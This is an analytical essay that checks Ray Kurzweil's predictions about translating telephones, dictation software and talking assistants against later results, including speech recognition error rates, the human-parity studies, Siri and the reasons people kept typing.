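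Translation became a built-in feature of ordinary phone calls only in the mid-2020s. Samsung introduced it on the Galaxy S24 in January 2024. Google followed in August 2025 with the Pixel 10, which speaks the translation in a voice resembling the caller's own, and Apple added call translation to the iPhone that September. The stronger version of the 2009 prediction in The Christian Science Monitor, with translation "in your voice", therefore came true about sixteen years late. Microsoft had shut down Skype in May 2025, before the Google and Apple launches.

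Some delay is unavoidable, however fast the computer is. In "Ich habe den Zug verpasst", the German speaker says "verpasst" last, but "missed" is the second word of the English translation. An interpreter has to either guess the verb or wait for it. Most of the 2019 products avoided the problem by making people take turns. Google offers a mode for its Pixel Buds that translates continuously into the wearer's ear, but the company's help page lists only translation from English into French, German, Italian and Spanish, and recommends a quiet place with one person speaking at a time.

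Accuracy is still a problem in 2026. Feinberg and colleagues took 14 passages from recordings of real doctors talking to patients, with the "ums" left in, and early in the year had Google Translate's voice mode translate them into six languages. Trained medical interpreters translated the same passages. Professional translators put both versions back into English, and a clinician who didn't know which was which judged whether the errors were clinically significant. The app made a clinically significant error in 33.3% of passages, against 4.8% for the interpreters. The app's rate was 14.3% for Spanish and Vietnamese, and 42.9% for Amharic, Arabic, Burmese and Swahili.

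The passages averaged 78.5 words, so each gave the app many chances to make a mistake, and the failure rate per sentence would be far lower. A researcher read the passages into the phone instead of playing the original recordings, which also gave the app an advantage. Even so, about one passage in seven contained a medically important mistake, and the app handles both of the languages tested relatively well.

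The 2026 paper *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT, Google Translate, and UD Talk for Chinese-to-Japanese Translation* tested the three programs on the exact wording of 20 hospital consultations. Professional interpreters gave ChatGPT a median of 5 out of 6 for accuracy, while Google Translate and UD Talk, another translation app, each got 2. Chinese and Japanese are both major languages, so Kurzweil would surely have called them a common pair, yet the quality of translation still depended heavily on the program. The programs worked from written dialogue, so the comparison doesn't show how well they would handle a noisy phone line.

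### Computing power, algorithms and data

If the law of accelerating returns is a sound basis for Kurzweil's dates, cheaper computation should be the main reason that translation improved. There is good evidence that it was at least necessary. Wu and colleagues mention that earlier attempts to train translators end to end had limited success. Their basic English–French network took about six days to train on 96 graphics processors, and running such networks for the public was too slow until Google used chips it had designed for the purpose. Kurzweil also deserves some credit because his 2019 chapter predicted that most computation would go into "massively parallel neural nets and genetic algorithms", and the neural nets, at least, turned out to be what translation needed.

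But extra computing power wouldn't have fixed the earlier designs. Wu and colleagues report that standard networks worked well with up to four layers, barely with six and very poorly beyond eight, so using the extra power to run a deeper network would have made translation worse. The solution was to add each layer's input to its output, which made deep networks trainable and required almost no extra computation. Attention was another new idea, which changed what information the decoder received.

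Data mattered as well. The same company runs the same kind of program on the same chips for Spanish and Armenian, yet the results differ widely, so a shortage of computing power doesn't explain the gap. Feinberg and colleagues attribute such gaps partly to a shortage of training data for smaller languages. Other factors must matter too, since Tagalog did better than Chinese in Taira's test, although there is surely much more translated Chinese to learn from. Kurzweil seems to have recognised the importance of data in 2011, when he praised Franz Och, who later led Google Translate, for using "the power of data to create intelligent systems".

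Kurzweil could reply that cheap computing also produced the data, by putting so much text online, and let researchers try more ideas. That is probably true, but it makes the law much less useful for setting dates, because nobody can use a price curve to predict when someone will invent attention. Even engineers who already had the hardware misjudged the timing. Google expected its neural system to take three years to launch, but it took thirteen and a half months. Kurzweil's two timetables for translating telephones were about a decade apart, and the law gives no way to choose between them.

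## Dictation and talking assistants, predicted for 2009 and 2019

Kurzweil gave his predictions about dictation and talking assistants lower grades than the ones about translation, and even those grades look generous. Yet dictation should have been the easiest of his speech predictions to fulfil, because it needs only speech recognition, and even a talking assistant has to handle only one language.

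### The 2009 claims and Kurzweil's concessions

Kurzweil predicted that in 2009 people would create "the majority of text" with dictation software, although they would still use keyboards. The software would be very accurate, "far more so than the human transcriptionists" of a few years earlier. His passage on education repeats the claim for students, who would mostly talk to their computers or point at them with a pencil-like device.

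Kurzweil predicted that language user interfaces (LUIs) would be "ubiquitous", and "quite responsive and precise" for simple purchases and inquiries. Many would have an animated face, so making a reservation would feel like a video call. Intelligent assistants would be "a primary interface" for information services. The listening machines for deaf people could also show an animated figure signing, and would have "eliminated the primary communication handicap associated with deafness".

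In the 2010 essay, Kurzweil graded all four predictions "partially correct", but he conceded in his comments that most of what they claimed had not happened. He wrote that dictation "does not represent the 'majority' of text created". His evidence for the dictation prediction was that two phone apps, Dragon Dictation and Google's mobile app, became popular in December 2009. He didn't compare the software with human transcriptionists. The only remaining claims are that dictation software existed and that keyboards were still in use, and both were already true when the book came out.

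He writes that animated assistants able to do business by voice "are not yet ubiquitous and probably won't be over the next few years", so he didn't expect the LUI prediction to come true soon. He also says that nobody had yet fully combined speech recognition, language understanding, problem solving and an animated personality in one product, so intelligent assistants of this kind could hardly have been a primary interface.

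The prediction about deaf users has the same problem. Kurzweil says that the dictation program Dragon NaturallySpeaking "could also be used" as a listening machine, but that its maker, Nuance, hadn't aimed it at deaf customers. Nor had anyone connected speech recognition to the animated signing. In the book, Molly says that her office mate's deafness is "not an issue at all", which goes far beyond having software that somebody could adapt for the purpose.

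Kurzweil gives himself partial credit in each case because the components existed, but he had predicted that people would be using the finished products. "Wrong" would be a fairer grade for dictation, intelligent assistants and the devices for deaf people. The language user interface (LUI) prediction is more debatable, mainly because of Siri.

### Counting errors

The accuracy of dictation software helps show whether dictation failed because the software was too poor or because people preferred typing. Suppose someone dictates the ten words "please send the signed contract to Anna before noon today", and the program writes "please do send a signed contract to Hannah before today". It has replaced two words ("the" and "Anna"), inserted one ("do") and dropped one ("noon"). The word error rate is the number of these mistakes divided by the number of words spoken, which here is 4/10, or 40%.

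The rate counts the "Hannah" mistake the same as any other, even though it sends the contract to the wrong person. Such mistakes matter most when a computer acts on the words. *Voice Agents* (2026) points out that one wrong name or number can change what an assistant does, even if it recognizes every other word correctly.

### The plateau

Speech recognition was improving quickly when Kurzweil was writing the book. Robert Fortner's *Rest in Peas* (2010), an essay on what he called the death of speech recognition, describes the early history. In 1985 the software from Kurzweil's company knew a thousand words, and users had to speak them one at a time. Error rates were still 90% in 1993 but fell below 50% within two years, and in 1997 Dragon Systems released a program that could handle natural speech. If error rates had kept halving every two years, they would have been below 1% by 2009.

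Fortner argued that progress had instead stopped in 2001, at an accuracy of about 80%, compared with up to 98% for people, and that more data and computing power no longer helped. He thought the method had reached a dead end because it relied on word statistics without understanding. Such a program will choose "serve as the inspiration" over "serve as the installation", even when the speaker means the second, because the first phrase is about ten times as common. Fortner concluded that Kurzweil's path from speech recognition to intelligent machines had a "missing link".

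The economist Arnold Kling endorsed Fortner's argument on EconLog (2010), but one of his readers objected that Fortner had chosen a curve that ended in 2002, while another curve for conversation in the same chart showed improvement until 2004. Others pointed out that programs trained on one user's voice did much better, and Nuance advertised 99% accuracy for its dictation software. That is a company's figure for a cooperative speaker, but it's more relevant to Kurzweil's prediction than a test on strangers' telephone calls. Speech Technology's *Why We Don't Have HAL 9000...Yet* compared Fortner's argument to declaring aeronautical engineering dead because airliners can't reach the moon.

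Later figures suggest that Fortner was right about a plateau but dated it too early. According to *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (2015), the best error rate on telephone conversations fell from 19.3% in 2000 to 15.2% in 2004, then stayed at about 15% for some years. Fortner's larger mistake was to think that no statistical method could get past that plateau, since IBM had reached 8.0% by 2015.

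Neural networks made dictation more accurate. Older programs looked at a short stretch of sound and predicted each word from the two or three before it. Neural networks can take in a much longer stretch and use everything the speaker has said so far to predict the next word. As with translation, more computing power did help once engineers used it to run a different kind of program.

### The dispute over human accuracy

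In 2016 Microsoft announced that its software could transcribe conversations as accurately as people do. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo et al., 2016) reports tests of the software on two sets of recorded telephone calls. In Switchboard, strangers discuss an assigned topic, and in CallHome, friends and relatives talk about whatever they like.

To get the human score, Microsoft added the recordings to its usual transcription supplier's weekly workload without saying they were a test. One person transcribed each recording and a second corrected it. This is a sensible way to measure ordinary professional work, but it doesn't show how well people can do when they try hard.

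IBM's researchers suspected that people could do better. Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017), in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, hired three transcribers, who listened to the calls three or four times, and a senior one, who checked the results. The best of the checked transcripts had far fewer errors than Microsoft's on CallHome:

| | Switchboard | CallHome |
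|---|---|---|
| Professionals, as Microsoft measured them | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Best transcriber, as IBM measured them | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| Microsoft's software, 2016 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's software, 2017 | 5.5% | 10.3% |
| Microsoft's software, later in 2017 | 5.1% | not tested |

Saon and colleagues also found that the software had been trained on recordings of 36 of the 40 speakers in the Switchboard test. They thought software could match human accuracy on Switchboard, but that doing so on CallHome was "a distant dream".

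Microsoft then improved its software to reach a 5.1% error rate on Switchboard, equal to that of IBM's best human transcriber (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2017, *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System*). Much of the gain came from combining programs that made different mistakes. Individual networks for recognising sounds had error rates of 8.0% to 8.8%. Averaging several of them cut this to about 7.2%, and better word prediction lowered it further. *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (2017), a companion paper, called human accuracy "a moving target", which seems right, since it depends on how much time and care the transcribers take.

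Software therefore matched careful professionals on one kind of telephone call about eight years after Kurzweil's date, but it did not become far more accurate than they were. Dictation is easier than these tests because the speaker is trying to be understood, and machines had matched people earlier on clearly read newspaper text. But Kurzweil offers no evidence that they had done so by 2009, let alone that they were far more accurate.

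### Accuracy in 2025 and 2026

*Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng et al., 2025) compared 86 speech recognition systems on 12 collections of recordings. By November 2026 its best average error rate was around 4.4%, according to *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026). The top system got about 2% of words wrong when people read aloud and 5–12% when they spoke spontaneously, whereas leading systems in 2005 had error rates of 20–30%. Accuracy is also good in many other languages. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Transcribe-2 is the fastest, most accurate and cheapest speech recognition model* (2026) reports an average error rate of 5.2% across 60 languages.

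These averages hide large differences between kinds of speech. For example, Scribe v2, a program from the company ElevenLabs, came first in the ranking described in The Decoder's *ElevenLabs and Google dominate Artificial Analysis' updated speech-to-text benchmark*, with an error rate of 2.3%. But *Sada-ASR* (2026) lists it at 24.5% on public Arabic test sets, which include several dialects. In *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?* (2026), a test on meetings with several speakers, its error rate was 30.4% on clean recordings and 35.8% on noisy ones.

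The meeting results matter most for deaf people, who often need to follow several people talking at once. Most of the programs in that test erred mainly by leaving words out. AssemblyAI's, for example, had a total error rate of 31.9% on the clean recordings, and dropped words accounted for 25.8 percentage points of it. Unlike a hearing person, a deaf reader may have no way of knowing that a transcript has skipped a sentence. Today's programs do well at transcribing one person speaking clearly, and a phone that can do that is still very useful. But speech recognition hasn't eliminated the communication barrier, which Kurzweil expected it to do by 2009.

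### Siri and the telephone menus

Siri came closer than anything else to Kurzweil's picture of a language interface. It launched as a free iPhone app in February 2010, and Kurzweil cites it in support of both the LUI prediction and the one about assistants. It could answer questions on many subjects, make recommendations and book restaurant tables. Apple bought the company and built Siri into the iPhone, starting with the 4S in October 2011.

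Kurzweil wrote that LUIs would tend to be "narrowly focused" on particular tasks, which describes the early Siri well. He was wrong about the animated face, but that seems a minor error. Siri was a working product of roughly the right kind, and it came out in February 2010, only weeks after his deadline, which is impressive for a ten-year forecast. He was much further off in predicting that LUIs would be ubiquitous in 2009, since Siri had not yet been released.

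In 2012, before recruiting volunteers for the larger assessments, Stuart Armstrong himself graded ten randomly chosen paragraphs of the 63 in the 2009 chapter. Three of the ten involved speech. He marked the dictation prediction false, the one about students' computers "weakly false", and the LUI prediction "weakly true", calling the last a near-perfect description of Siri apart from the visible personality. He graded generously, allowing two extra years and reading "ubiquitous" to mean that one could find the technology everywhere, even if most people didn't own it. Even at the end of those two years, Siri had been part of the iPhone for less than three months.

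Several of his readers disagreed. One noted that only some iPhones could run Siri, and guessed that 5–10% of the people he knew with Siri used it every day. Another defended Kurzweil, arguing that he had been writing about routine business and that almost every large company now had a telephone menu that recognised speech. A third replied that such menus accept only a fixed set of answers, such as "one".

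The third reader has the better argument about such menus, because Kurzweil defined an LUI as combining speech recognition with an understanding of natural language. Recognizing the word "one" doesn't require that understanding. Fortner gave the same example and said that a spoken "one" works about as well as pressing the button. Another reader tried his local cinema's telephone line, which had trouble even with the names of towns and films, so some menus also failed the "responsive and precise" part of the prediction.

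Armstrong's overall score was five predictions true to some extent, four false and one split. He then estimated the share of all Kurzweil's predictions that were true, starting from the assumption that any share p was equally likely. If the split prediction has an even chance of counting as a success, the probability of each value of p is proportional to

p⁵(1 − p)⁵ + p⁶(1 − p)⁴

The average of this distribution is about 55%. Kurzweil's own figure of 86% is at about its 99th percentile, so he looks badly overconfident even under this more lenient grading.

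The calculation assumes Armstrong's ten grades are right, but a reader who required every part of a paragraph to be correct gave Kurzweil only 10–20% on the same ten paragraphs. The comparison is also a little unfair to Kurzweil, because he graded single statements while Armstrong graded whole paragraphs. Kurzweil's overconfidence about speech is easier to establish, because we can compare his grades directly with his concessions.

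### The 2019 claims

Kurzweil predicted that in 2019 keyboards would still exist but be rare, and that people would interact with computers mostly through spoken conversation and through gestures with "hands, fingers, and facial expressions". The "vast majority of transactions" would involve a simulated person with a realistic animated personality, who would talk with the customer and understand natural language well. Deaf people would routinely read what others were saying on displays in their glasses or contact lenses.

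Kurzweil says that people communicate with computers as they would with a human assistant. Swiping and tapping on a touchscreen are arguably finger gestures, but people don't communicate with an assistant that way, so they don't make the claim about interaction partly true. Touchscreens don't support the claim about keyboards either, because most people who wrote a message on a phone in 2019 used an on-screen keyboard, and laptops still had physical ones.

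The prediction about transactions was wrong by a wide margin. People who paid by card in a shop or clicked a button to order a book didn't deal with a simulated person. Smart speakers and phone assistants could take some spoken orders, but they had no faces and handled a small part of everyday commerce. Counting smart speaker owners wouldn't show how much people used speech instead of typing, since an owner could ask for the weather every morning and type for the rest of the day. Lens displays for deaf people weren't in routine use, although phone captions could do part of the same job.

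In 2019, most people with access to dictation still typed. Poor speech recognition was a much weaker explanation for this than it had been in 2009, because software could now transcribe a clear speaker about as well as a person could. People could also talk to the phones they already carried. Assistants still couldn't hold the open-ended conversations Kurzweil described, which limited what people could do by voice, but this doesn't explain the typing, since dictation doesn't require a conversation.

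### Why people kept typing

Recognition errors explain much of the early resistance to dictation. Suppose someone types 50 words a minute, speaks 150, and needs five seconds to find and correct each error. Typing a 300-word letter takes six minutes. Dictating it takes two, but a word error rate of 20% leaves 60 errors, which take another five minutes to correct, so typing is faster. At 5% there are 15 errors, and dictation takes three and a quarter minutes including corrections. Under these assumptions, dictation becomes faster once the error rate drops below 16%.

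That threshold applies to text the writer has already composed. Kurzweil's prediction was about creating text, so the comparison should include time spent thinking. If the writer also needs ten minutes to think, dictation at a 5% error rate saves less than three minutes out of sixteen, which may not be enough to make anyone switch.

Jeff Atwood, a programmer, argued in Coding Horror's *Whatever Happened to Voice Recognition?* that even perfect recognition wouldn't make speech a good way to control a computer. Speech tends to be rambling, and a room full of people talking to their machines would be unbearable. Pointing at things is also easier with a mouse, since a user who tells a spreadsheet to "total this column" has to explain which column instead of just clicking on it. Atwood was too pessimistic about the software, which he thought might disappear as handwriting recognition had, but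 these objections apply however accurate it becomes.

Noise is the strongest reason to type in offices, trains and classrooms, where others can also overhear a private message, but it doesn't explain why people type when alone at home. Editing probably matters more there, at least for longer documents, because writers constantly go back to move a phrase or change a word. It hardly matters for a short text message. Habit must play some part too, but people switched from physical keys to touchscreens within a few years, so habit alone can't have been a very strong barrier.

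One of Armstrong's readers reported that the head of his research group, who had hurt his hands by typing too much, wrote his journal papers with speech recognition software. The software was therefore good enough for demanding work by 2012 at the latest, at least for someone with a strong reason to use it, which most writers lacked.

In the 2010 essay, Kurzweil argued that pocket computers created a demand for dictation because they lacked easy keyboards. But in the same essay, while defending his prediction that most portable computers wouldn't have keyboards, he noted that the iPad's touchscreen could turn into "various types of keyboards". Phone touchscreens could do the same, so phone owners had a tolerable way to type and much less need to dictate.
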